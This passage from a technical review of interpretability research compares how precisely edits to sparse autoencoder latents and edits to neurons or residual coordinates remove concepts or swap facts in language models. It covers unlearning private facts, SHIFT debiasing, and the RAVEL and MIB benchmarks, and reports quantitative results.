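| Latents, weak | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Latents, strong | 60 | 18 | 3.3 | 42 |

Editing latents does half as much damage as editing neurons at either target effect, but comparing edits of different strengths can hide this. Comparing the weak neuron edit with the strong latent edit would wrongly favor neurons on the ratio of target effect to damage (5 against 3.3), and comparing the strong neuron edit with the weak latent edit would wrongly favor them on target effect minus damage (24 against 18).

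Researchers can compare methods fairly by running each one at many strengths, plotting the side effects against the target effect, and comparing the curves at the same target effect. Shi and colleagues also call for measuring the target response over a range of strengths, along with protected behaviour and general ability. A single strength isn't enough, because methods respond differently as strength increases. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), doubling the strength multiplied the perplexity ratio, a measure of damage to the model's predictions, by 1.60 for one type of SAE and by 4.34 for another. The curves may also cross, in which case the better method depends on how large a target effect the researcher needs. If one method never reaches that effect, the study should report the failure instead of comparing the method at a weaker setting.

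Researchers can also set a limit on damage and compare target effects within it. For unlearning, Karvonen and colleagues discard every setting that lowers accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, then report the best unlearning among the rest. This gives a single number per SAE, but it ignores any setting that narrowly misses the limit.

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compares methods at equal target effect, which measures the side effects each method causes for the same result. It also compares them at equal change to the activations, which measures how large a target effect each method produces with a change of a given size.

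### Random and matched controls

Ablating almost any large enough set of units harms a model, so a large drop on the target task does not prove that the researcher chose the right ones. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of the same size, with the same mix of unit types, from outside the chosen set. If ablating the chosen units lowers accuracy by 60 points and ablating the random ones lowers it by 10, the choice of units accounts for only 50 points of the drop.

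Random latents are a poor control unless they are active, because almost any chosen set would look important next to inactive ones. Li and Subramani draw their random latents only from those with an attribution score on at least one training example.

A stricter control uses latents that fire about as often as the target. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, used 20 such controls for each latent or set of latents they removed. (Their model estimates the direction of neutrinos, not text, but the method carries over.) They kept very active latents out of the control pool, because removing those damages the whole reconstruction. They then computed

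$$z = \frac{T - \text{mean}(T_{\text{control}})}{\text{sd}(T_{\text{control}})},$$

where $T$ is the effect of removing the target. If the target costs 12 points and the controls cost 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, then $z = 4$. In one of their real tests, removing a latent raised the model's error by 0.034°, but removing the matched controls raised it by 0.024°, so there was little sign that the model needed that latent in particular.

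For steering, the equivalent control is a push of the same size in a random direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how far steering moved a model's predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At a strength of 20, the divergence was 0.076 for the chosen direction and 0.041 for a random one. At 40, it was 0.303 and 0.181. At all five strengths in the study, the random push produced more than half as much divergence as the chosen one.

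### Handling the reconstruction error

A useful baseline is the damage the SAE does with no latent edited. In the neutrino model, the unedited reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, while replacing the activation with its mean moved it by 56°. These two figures provide a scale for judging the effect of any single latent.

Studies of language models often report the loss recovered instead,

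$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H - H_0},$$

where $H$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the loss recovered is 97%. That sounds nearly perfect, but the extra loss of 0.2 could easily exceed the side effects under study.

This extra loss distorts specificity scores when a study doesn't add the reconstruction error back. Hatua and colleagues pass the edited reconstruction to the model and measure the increase in loss over the original model's. Suppose the reconstruction alone adds 0.3 to the loss on both the forget set and the retain set, and the edit adds another 0.5 on the forget set and 0.05 on the retain set. The edit's own selectivity is 0.5/0.05, or 10, but the measured selectivity is 0.8/0.35, or about 2.3. A larger dictionary with a better reconstruction would get a higher score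 even if its latents were no more specific.

Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back removes this distortion, but the error can contain part of the target concept, and editing latents can't remove that part. In Li and Subramani's SAEs, the error accounted for 6% to 53% of the activation variance, depending on the layer. They recorded the error on the unedited run and kept it fixed, so after an ablation in an early layer, the later layers still received their original errors, which may have undone some of the damage.

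Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in some of their tests but not in their version of the RAVEL test. Including it there often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, probably because the error for Paris still contains some information about France. Reporting results with and without the error, next to those for the unedited reconstruction, would show how much a comparison depends on this choice.

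## Removing a concept: masked neurons against masked latents

To make a model stop recognising sports stories but still recognise stories about business, science and world affairs, you could find the neurons or latents that respond to sports and switch them off. Fereidouni and colleagues compared masking neurons with masking latents in two models, on five datasets and with five suppression methods. Latents usually scored higher, but the margin depended heavily on the method and disappeared with the crudest one.

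The study's "neurons" are residual coordinates, so it bears on the prediction about MLP neurons only indirectly.

### Five ways to suppress a unit

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama. Those on Gemma used four SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Two had about 16,000 latents and two had about 65,000, with between 93 and 285 latents active on a typical token. Those on DeepSeek used one SAE from a similar collection, Llama Scope. In each dataset the model must choose a label: the part of speech of a word, the type of a named entity, the topic of a news story, the emotion in a short text, or the category of an encyclopedia entry (from the DBpedia dataset).

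The researchers made every edit after the last block, just before the model turns its activations into output scores, and only on the token where the model gives its label, so no later layer could amplify or repair a side effect. An edit this late can also stop the model from naming a concept without changing anything earlier layers computed about it.

Full masking, the simplest of the five methods, zeroes the units with the highest average activation on the target concept. This can select units that aren't specific to the concept, since a unit may be very active on sports stories because it is very active on all stories. The lists of the top 80 units for each of four parts of speech overlapped by about 38% for residual coordinates and 18% for latents in one of the smaller SAEs.

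The other four methods suppress units only partially:

- Range masking suppresses the same highly active units, but only when their activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept.
- Adaptive dampening scales those units down by an amount that depends on how far the activation is from that average.
- AURA, which other researchers designed to make models less toxic, measures how well each unit's activation separates the target concept from the rest. It scales down every unit that does better than chance, by the same factor on every input.
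- Attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), which Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, works out how likely it is that a particular activation came from the target concept, and shrinks it accordingly.

For APP, let $p_j(x \mid m)$ be the density of unit $j$'s activations at the value $x$ when the input belongs to concept $m$. If all concepts are equally common, the probability that the value $x$ came from the target concept $t$ is

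$$\pi_j(x) = \frac{p_j(x \mid t)}{\sum_m p_j(x \mid m)}.$$

If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on the target concept, APP replaces $x$ with

$$x' = \begin{cases} \left(1 - \pi_j(x)\right) x & \text{if } |x - \mu_j| \le 2.5\,\sigma_j, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a unit's activation is 50, a value with density 0.06 on sports stories, 0.02 on business stories and 0.01 on each of the other two topics. Then $\pi = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6$, and APP cuts the activation to 20. At a value that is common only on business stories, $\pi$ is close to zero and the activation hardly changes. If a unit's activations have the same distribution on all four topics, $\pi = 0.25$ at every value, so the unit loses a quarter of its activation even though that activation carries no information about the topic. This may be fairly harmless, because the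 model rescales the whole vector before it computes the output scores, so shrinking every coordinate by the same fraction would make no difference.

### Accuracy and confidence on Gemma

The two main scores are difference-in-drops for accuracy and for confidence. With four SAEs, five datasets and two scores, there are 40 comparisons between latents and residual coordinates for each method. The table shows how many of these comparisons had higher scores for latents.

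| Method | Latents scored higher (of 40) |
|---|---|
| AURA | 40 |
| APP | 38 |
| Adaptive dampening | 29 |
| Range masking | 22 |
| Full masking | 19 |

The 40 comparisons are not independent, because each result for coordinates appears in four of them, and the tables come from a single run. Both losses under APP were on parts of speech, with the same small SAE. The 19 wins under full masking were mostly on accuracy, where latents won 15 of 20 comparisons, compared with only 4 of 20 on confidence.

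The next table shows target effects and side effects separately, which makes them easier to judge. The results are for DBpedia, which has 14 categories, and the SAE with 65,000 latents, of which 93 are typically active. All figures are drops in accuracy, in points.

| Method | Coordinates: target | Coordinates: others | Latents: target | Latents: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
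| AURA | 17.0 | 7.7 | 41.3 | 5.5 |
| Adaptive dampening | 23.9 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 18.9 |
| Range masking | 35.7 | 18.9 | 41.2 | 15.9 |
| Full masking | 36.4 | 19.4 | 41.3 | 13.8 |

This is good evidence that editing latents has fewer side effects than editing residual coordinates. Editing coordinates lowered accuracy by 36 points on the target and 19 points elsewhere, whereas APP on latents lowered it by 41 points on the target and about one elsewhere. The results were similar for parts of speech, where AURA on latents from the same SAE lowered accuracy by 61.5 points on the target and 20.9 on the rest, while adaptive dampening of coordinates lowered it by 56.7 and 40.9. However, the researchers ran each method at only one strength, so a stronger version of APP might have removed more of the concept from the coordinates with only a modest loss of accuracy elsewhere.

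The table also shows that side effects depend heavily on the editing method. All five edits to latents in the same SAE lowered accuracy on the target by almost the same amount, probably because it could fall no further, but the damage to other categories ranged from 1.2 to 18.9 points.

### Why full masking did so badly

Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that coarse suppression fails to exploit how well latents separate concepts. They measure separability on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how different a unit's activations are for different concepts. On DBpedia it averaged 0.41 for Gemma's residual coordinates and 0.68 for latents in the larger, sparser SAE. Across models and datasets, separability correlated with the accuracy score at 0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. (The measure is a little generous to latents, because a unit that is active for only one concept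 automatically gets a 1, and latents are often silent.)

Full masking suppresses units completely and chooses them without considering the other concepts, whereas APP and AURA use the other concepts to decide how much to suppress each unit. The study doesn't test zeroing the units that best distinguish the target concept, so full masking's poor results could come from the choice of units, the complete suppression, or both.

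The number of masked units is another problem. Full masking on Gemma covers the top 20% or 30% of units, if that is what the paper's settings of 0.2 and 0.3 mean. Thirty percent of Gemma's 2,304 residual coordinates is about 690. Thirty percent of the 16,384 latents would be about 4,900, but the researchers exclude latents that fire on fewer than a tenth of a concept's examples. If 116 latents are active on a typical token, at most about 1,160 can fire on a tenth or more of the examples. Full masking may therefore have zeroed every latent that passed the filter, which would make it a poor test of precise editing. The results for parts of speech fit this explanation, because with all four SAEs, accuracy on the other parts of speech fell exactly as far as accuracy on the target.

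Those drops ranged from 58 to 68 points, depending on the SAE. If masking reduced accuracy to zero, the drops equal the starting accuracies, which therefore differed between SAEs even though the underlying model was the same. The researchers probably measured starting accuracy with the SAE's reconstruction already in place. This keeps reconstruction error from inflating the drops, but it also leaves out any accuracy the model lost when the SAE was inserted.

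### Perplexity

The table shows how much each edit raised perplexity under full masking. For Gemma's latents, it gives the range across the four SAEs.

| Units masked | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coordinates | 22.9 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemma, latents | 1.7–5.9 | 4.8–16.3 | 5.5–8.1 | 3.9–9.5 | 3.0–8.7 |
| DeepSeek, coordinates | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
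| DeepSeek, latents | 23.1 | 31.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 29.0 |

On Gemma, masking latents raised perplexity less than masking neurons did in all 20 comparisons. One possible reason is the outliers that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream. A rule that picks the units with the highest average activation will tend to pick any coordinate that is always large, whatever the concept, and zeroing that coordinate would disturb nearly everything the model does. If so, a few such coordinates could cause much of the damage, and a better rule would avoid them.

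The smaller increases for latents do not prove that masking them was harmless. The lowest figure for Gemma's latents, 1.7, came from an edit that lowered accuracy by about 68 points on both the target part of speech and the others.

The result was the reverse on DeepSeek, where editing latents raised perplexity more than editing coordinates on every dataset and for all five methods, including APP. Reconstruction error may explain some of the increase, if the researchers compared the edited SAE with the original model. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because AURA raised perplexity by 2.5 on parts of speech, while APP raised it by 7.1 with the same SAE.

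With APP, the advantage of latents over coordinates is also less clear on perplexity than on accuracy, even on Gemma, where perplexity rose more with latents in 14 of 20 comparisons. Those increases were all below 0.9, though, and the latent edits usually had larger target effects. DeepSeek's emotions test is a rare case where the target effects were nearly equal. APP lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 10.6 points with coordinates and 9.8 with latents. Accuracy on the other emotions fell by less than a point with either, so the two edits looked equally specific by that measure, but perplexity rose by 0.03 with coordinates and 1.32 with latents.

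Another DeepSeek result shows a weakness of the confidence score. Fully masking latents scored 0.744 on emotions, against 0.135 for coordinates. The model's confidence fell by 33 points on the target emotion but rose by 41.5 points on the others, and this rise increased the score. The rise is a large change to behaviour that the edit was supposed to leave alone, even if more confidence in a correct answer may be welcome.

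### Erasing private facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, did use MLP neurons and reported a large advantage for latents. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a nonexistent person's phone number, and then tried to erase those facts. They worded each question six ways to see whether a fact that seemed to be gone would come back under a different wording. To check for damage, they asked the model unrelated questions and measured perplexity. The scores below are approximate.

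| Measure | Using latents | Using neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private question no longer answered | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Reworded private question no longer answered | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated question still answered | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The neuron edit damaged more unrelated answers than the latent edit even though it erased fewer private ones, so a stronger edit doesn't explain the extra damage. A weaker neuron edit might have spared more unrelated answers, but it would presumably have erased even fewer private ones.

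However, this is really a comparison of two weight edits, not of ablating latents with ablating neurons. Chen and colleagues wanted a permanent change, so both methods set weights in the MLP's down-projection to zero. For the neuron edit, they removed the output vector $w_j$ of each chosen neuron, as Dai and colleagues had done. For the latent edit, they took each chosen latent's decoder direction, found the MLP neurons on which its weight exceeded 0.1 in magnitude, and zeroed output weights belonging to those neurons. Chen and colleagues describe this as removing selected weights rather than whole output vectors, but their final formula identifies only the neuron, not which of its weights to remove.

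The latents are therefore used to choose which MLP neurons to edit. The edited weights are zero on every input, so the gate that normally makes a latent selective has no effect. If the result holds up, an SAE can be a better guide to which neuron weights to delete than the paper's attribution method for neurons. The result could even be seen as encouraging for neuron editing, since the successful edit also changed neurons.

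The researchers also used different rules to select latents and neurons. They chose latents that were at least 30% as active as the most active one, but chose neurons by integrated gradients, a version of the step-by-step attribution method in *Knowledge Neurons*. A single fact could involve 20 or more neurons and typically fewer latents, and the researchers did not match the number of weights they deleted. The description of the SAEs is also unclear. The researchers write that the latents came from the residual stream after the MLP, but the decoder directions of such latents have no entries for individual MLP neurons. The formula therefore only makes sense for an SAE trained on the MLP's hidden layer.

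A separate experiment in the same paper does ablate latents directly. Removing the most active latent in the residual stream lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing the top neuron. But the researchers did not add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that error may have caused some of the drop.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Sometimes the concept to remove is one that a model relies on when it shouldn't. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such a case from a set of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learned mostly to detect gender. They wanted to make it use profession instead, without showing it any male nurses or female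 professors.

Their method, called SHIFT, has a person decide what to remove. The researchers first used attribution to find the latents that most influenced the classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. They read examples of text on which each latent fired, judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession, and set those latents to zero. An optional final step retrains the classifier on the same biased data.

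They had planned to do the same with neurons, but could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they built a best case for neurons by using balanced data with correct labels to find the 55 or 43 neurons most responsible for detecting gender. SHIFT never uses these labels. They built a best case for latents in the same way. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, in percent. Ideally, the classifier's output would match gender only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

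| Edit | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, best case | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Latents, best case | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |

Masking latents clearly worked better than masking neurons here, and a person without balanced labels chose the latents about as well as a procedure that used such labels. With retraining, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on balanced data from the start, which scored 93.0% on Pythia and 95.0% on Gemma.

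The neuron edit, though, mostly shows a weak effect on its target. It did not reduce the classifier's reliance on gender in Gemma and reduced it somewhat in Pythia, where accuracy on profession rose by almost 14 points. Marks and colleagues attribute the weak results to the neurons also being useful for detecting profession. That may be right, but an edit can also fail because it is too small. In the same paper's tests of subject–verb agreement, removing a few latents destroyed the models' performance, whereas doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. By that standard, removing 43 neurons in Gemma is a very small edit. The comparison would have been fairer if the number of neurons had been increased until both edits removed the same amount of gender information.

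The researchers also set latents to zero but neurons to their average, and they retrained the classifier after SHIFT but not after the neuron edit. They used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's activations, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity, so this was not a test of MLP neurons in particular.

The latent edit also had side effects. On Gemma, SHIFT left accuracy on profession at 76%, compared with 95% after retraining. Retraining changed only the linear classifier, so the activations must still have contained the information about profession, and the edit had disrupted how the old classifier used it. A researcher who can retrain whatever reads the activations can therefore tolerate some damage that would matter in a language model left as it is. The experiment did not test whether the edited models could still predict ordinary text.

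### Choosing better neurons

If a poor choice of units explains some of the damage from neuron edits, a better choice should reduce it. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with MLP neurons and words that have two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They began by questioning how researchers identify polysemantic neurons, since a neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may simply respond to the word "bank" rather than combine two unrelated concepts.

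To tell the cases apart, they compared each neuron's activations on sentences with meaning A and meaning B:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the two meanings and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation. They called a neuron sense-selective if this index was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. Less than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

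On the token for the ambiguous word, they then set groups of 142 neurons across all layers of GPT-2 to their average activations. The table shows the change in perplexity on sentences using each meaning of the word, averaged over 53 words. Specificity is the size of the difference between the two changes.

| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Meaning A | Meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
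| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Selective for A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |

The two sense-selective groups have an average specificity of 1.59, 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group. The result for meaning B is impressive for a supposedly blunt tool, with perplexity rising by 2.62 on the intended sentences and by 0.10 on the others. The result for meaning A is much weaker. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity on meaning A sentences more than ablating the selective neurons did, though in the opposite direction. The sense-blind group also scores low partly because removing it had very little effect on either meaning, so the ratio of 6.6 reflects the weakness of that edit as much as its imprecision.

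The advantage of sense-selective neurons may shrink in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating them changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random neurons, but at 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried protecting sense-blind neurons while using ROME, which rewrites MLP weights to change a model's predictions. This improved the selectivity of the edits only from 0.519 to 0.540.

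They did not ablate latents, but they found that many latents have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words, depending on the SAE and the layer, failed to distinguish the two meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One latent in a GPT-2 SAE fired on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Suppressing it to remove any one of those meanings would disturb many others, so latents need to be selected as carefully as neurons.

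The case for latents is therefore strongest when a researcher has labelled examples of the target concept and its neighbours, and suppresses each unit according to how well it distinguishes them. In that fairly narrow setting, editing latents removes more of the target and harms the neighbours less than editing residual coordinates. Editing latents does not reliably give better perplexity, and none of these experiments compared ablating MLP neurons with ablating latents when both were chosen by the same rule and had the same effect on the target. AURA's rule would suit such a test because it can rank either kind of unit by how well it separates the target from everything else.

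## Changing one fact about a city and keeping another

To make a model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, an edit has to replace one fact about the city and leave the others alone, which removing a concept won't do. *RAVEL* tests this kind of edit, and its disentangle score gives equal weight to the fact that should change and the facts that shouldn't. Directions learned from labelled examples have done best on the test by a wide margin. SAE latents have mostly done no better than residual coordinates, and often worse.

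### Swapping activations between prompts

RAVEL covers facts about 3,552 cities, such as their country, continent and language. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and records the activation at the last token of the city's name. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt about Paris and overwrites part of the activation at the last token of "Paris" with the values from Tokyo. These values always come from a real input, whereas zero ablation and clamping can give a unit a value that it never has in normal use.

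The edit affects only one token, so the test shows little about damage to ordinary text. The test also removes the advantage latents get from their gate, because the researcher has already chosen the token.

The test is slightly odd because a city's country determines its continent. If a later layer computes the continent from the country, even a perfectly precise edit to the country will change the continent, and the test will count this as a side effect. In Llama 2 7B, all five supervised methods in *RAVEL* had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though they separated language from continent more easily. A perfect score may therefore be impossible for some pairs of facts.

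### Learning what to swap

One way to choose the units is to train a binary mask. If $x_b$ and $x_s$ are the activations from the base and source prompts, the edited activation is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x_b + m \odot x_s, \qquad m_j = \sigma(\theta_j / T),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers $\theta_j$ so that the model gives the source city's country but the base city's continent. The temperature $T$ starts high and falls during training, which forces each $m_j$ towards 0 (keep) or 1 (swap). With $\theta_j = 0.5$, for example, $m_j$ is 0.51 at a temperature of 10 and 0.99 at 0.1. To choose latents instead, the researcher applies the mask to the latents' activations and runs the decoder on the result.

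A mask can choose only among the units it is given. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns the directions. If the columns of $Q$ are a few learned directions of length one, all at right angles, DAS swaps the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$x' = x_b + QQ^\top (x_s - x_b).$$

A two-dimensional example shows why this can help. Suppose country lies along (0.71, 0.71) and continent along (0.71, −0.71). If Paris has a strength of 1 on both and Tokyo has −1 on both, then Paris is (1.41, 0) and Tokyo is (−1.41, 0).

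| Edit to Paris | Result | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap coordinate 1 | (−1.41, 0) | Tokyo's | Tokyo's |
| Swap coordinate 2 | (1.41, 0) | Paris's | Paris's |
| Swap along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1.41) | Tokyo's | Paris's |

No choice of coordinates can change only the country, but DAS can do so with one direction. Coordinates can therefore fail this test even without superposition, because they do not align with the directions that encode the facts.

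### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran an early comparison on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Because the model knows little geography, they put five solved examples in each prompt and kept only cities whose country and continent the model knew. Each city's name also had to be a single token. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs of base and source. They trained masks on 70% of the pairs and tested them on 20%, so the same cities appeared in both sets.

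They tested four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs partly to preserve the model's output, and trained the second to preserve activations in later layers too. The table shows the results, in percent, of editing the country at layer 1. The last column gives the model's accuracy using the SAE's reconstruction without an edit.

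| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle score | Active units swapped | Accuracy with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 76 | 100 |
| OpenAI latents | 95 | 51 | 73 | 71 | 95 |
| Residual coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 89 | 100 |
| Apollo latents, second SAE | 86 | 33 | 59 | 67 | 1 |
| Apollo latents, first SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 70 | 67 |
| Bloom latents | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 | 56 |

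DAS shows that country and continent can be separated in this model, at least for these cities. The best latents roughly matched the coordinates, and the other three sets did worse. At layer 5, DAS again scored 94, the coordinates 73, the OpenAI latents 70, the Bloom latents 64 and the two sets of Apollo latents 44 each.

### What the coordinate baseline was worth

Despite its score of 71, the mask may have done little more than turn one city into another. It swapped 89% of the coordinates and kept the right continent only 46% of the time.

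Replacing the whole vector would change the country for nearly every pair and keep the right continent whenever the two cities shared one. If 24 of the 40 cities were on one continent, 12 on another and 4 on a third, 46% of the pairs would share a continent. Replacing the whole vector would then score (100 + 46)/2 = 73, slightly more than the learned mask.

The results for editing the continent fit this explanation. The mask swapped only 12% of the coordinates. It kept the country 97% of the time but produced the new continent only 48% of the time, for a score of 72. With the same invented cities, making no edit would score 73. So the coordinate masks seem to have swapped nearly everything when editing the country and nearly nothing when editing the continent, as in the two-dimensional example.

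The OpenAI latents had almost the same pattern, with 95% and 51% when editing the country and 97% and 49% when editing the continent. The best latents and the coordinates therefore probably both failed to separate the facts, and their tie is poor evidence that they are equally precise.

Reconstruction error explains some of the lower scores. Before any edit, with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction in place at layer 1, the model got only 56% of one set of prompts right and 47% of the other. Even a perfect edit through that SAE would probably have scored only about 50, not far above the 43 it actually scored. The SAE's score rose to 64 at layer 5, where its reconstruction preserved more of the facts.

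The Apollo SAEs fit this account less well. At layer 5, their reconstructions preserved 83% to 84% of the answers on the country prompts, but their latents scored only 44. At layer 1, the second Apollo SAE's reconstruction left the model with 1% accuracy, while edits through the same SAE changed the country correctly 86% of the time. These layer 1 figures are hard to reconcile unless the two measurements used the SAE in different ways.

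### Larger models and more tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, trained masks on both coordinates and latents, and reported the effect of swapping the whole vector.

Besides RAVEL, they used three tasks in which they tried to swap a step in the model's reasoning. In two of them, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions from the ARC dataset, they tried to swap either the position of the right answer in the list or the letter that labels it. In the third, two-digit addition, they tried to swap whether the model carries a one. The score is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the intended answer. On RAVEL, half of the tests require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same.

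The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and model | DAS | Coordinates | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
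| Language, Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Colours, letter, Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colours, letter, Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colours, position, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colours, position, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Science, letter, Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
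| Science, letter, Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Science, position, Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Science, position, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carrying a one, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carrying a one, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Averaged over layers, coordinates beat latents in all 16 rows. At the best layer they won 13, and the latents' three wins were by a single point each. DAS had the highest average in every row except carrying in Gemma, where no method found much. (Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, and there may be no single "carry" value to swap.)

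This is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 result, because here the coordinates clearly beat swapping the whole vector in most rows. On RAVEL, the coordinates score only one to four points higher than the latents. On some facts, the latents do only about as well as swapping the whole vector. For the country in Gemma, the latents scored 49 on average and 56 at the best layer, while swapping the whole vector scored 49 and 57.

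The gap is wider on the multiple-choice tasks, averaging about ten points. The rows for the answer letter may help explain why. At the best layer, swapping the whole vector worked 100% of the time, presumably because the vector there held the answer and little else. A mask can select every latent, which would give the same result if the SAE captured everything in the activation. But the Gemma latents reached only 90% and 89% on the two tasks, so either the SAE missed some of what carries the answer or training failed to find the best mask. Masks on coordinates reached 99% on both, so training a mask can work well there.

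Mueller and colleagues call a coordinate of any hidden vector a "neuron", and the neurons in this table are coordinates of the residual stream. The benchmark therefore doesn't test MLP neurons, which have been a stronger baseline on other tasks.

Supervised methods have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. Only one team entered this part, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the learned features through a nonlinear function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama, the first raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. It didn't help with carrying a one, scoring 53 compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

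These gains should be interpreted with some caution, because a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a fact itself instead of finding where the model stores it. Arad and colleagues call for more checks for this problem. The more flexible of the two extensions did no better on RAVEL than the simpler one, which is mildly reassuring.

### Do better SAEs help?

An SAE may encode a city's country and continent in the same latent because training rewards it for using fewer latents at a time. For example, every Indian city is in Asia, so the India latent can encode both facts, while a separate latent fires on Asian cities outside India. Mumbai then activates one latent instead of two. This is called feature absorption, and it means that swapping the India latent changes the continent too.

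Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce this problem. They contain small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which makes the SAE more likely to keep latents for general concepts such as Asia. Karvonen and colleagues ran the RAVEL test on Gemma 2 2B and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best among dictionaries of 65,000 latents with 40 to 200 active at a time. Scores generally rose with the number of active latents. The researchers suggest that when very few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts.

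But reducing absorption may not be enough. *C²R* (2026) added a training penalty that reduced both absorption and the splitting of one concept among several latents, but the resulting SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary SAEs. Absorption fell less than it does in Matryoshka SAEs, so a larger reduction might still have helped.

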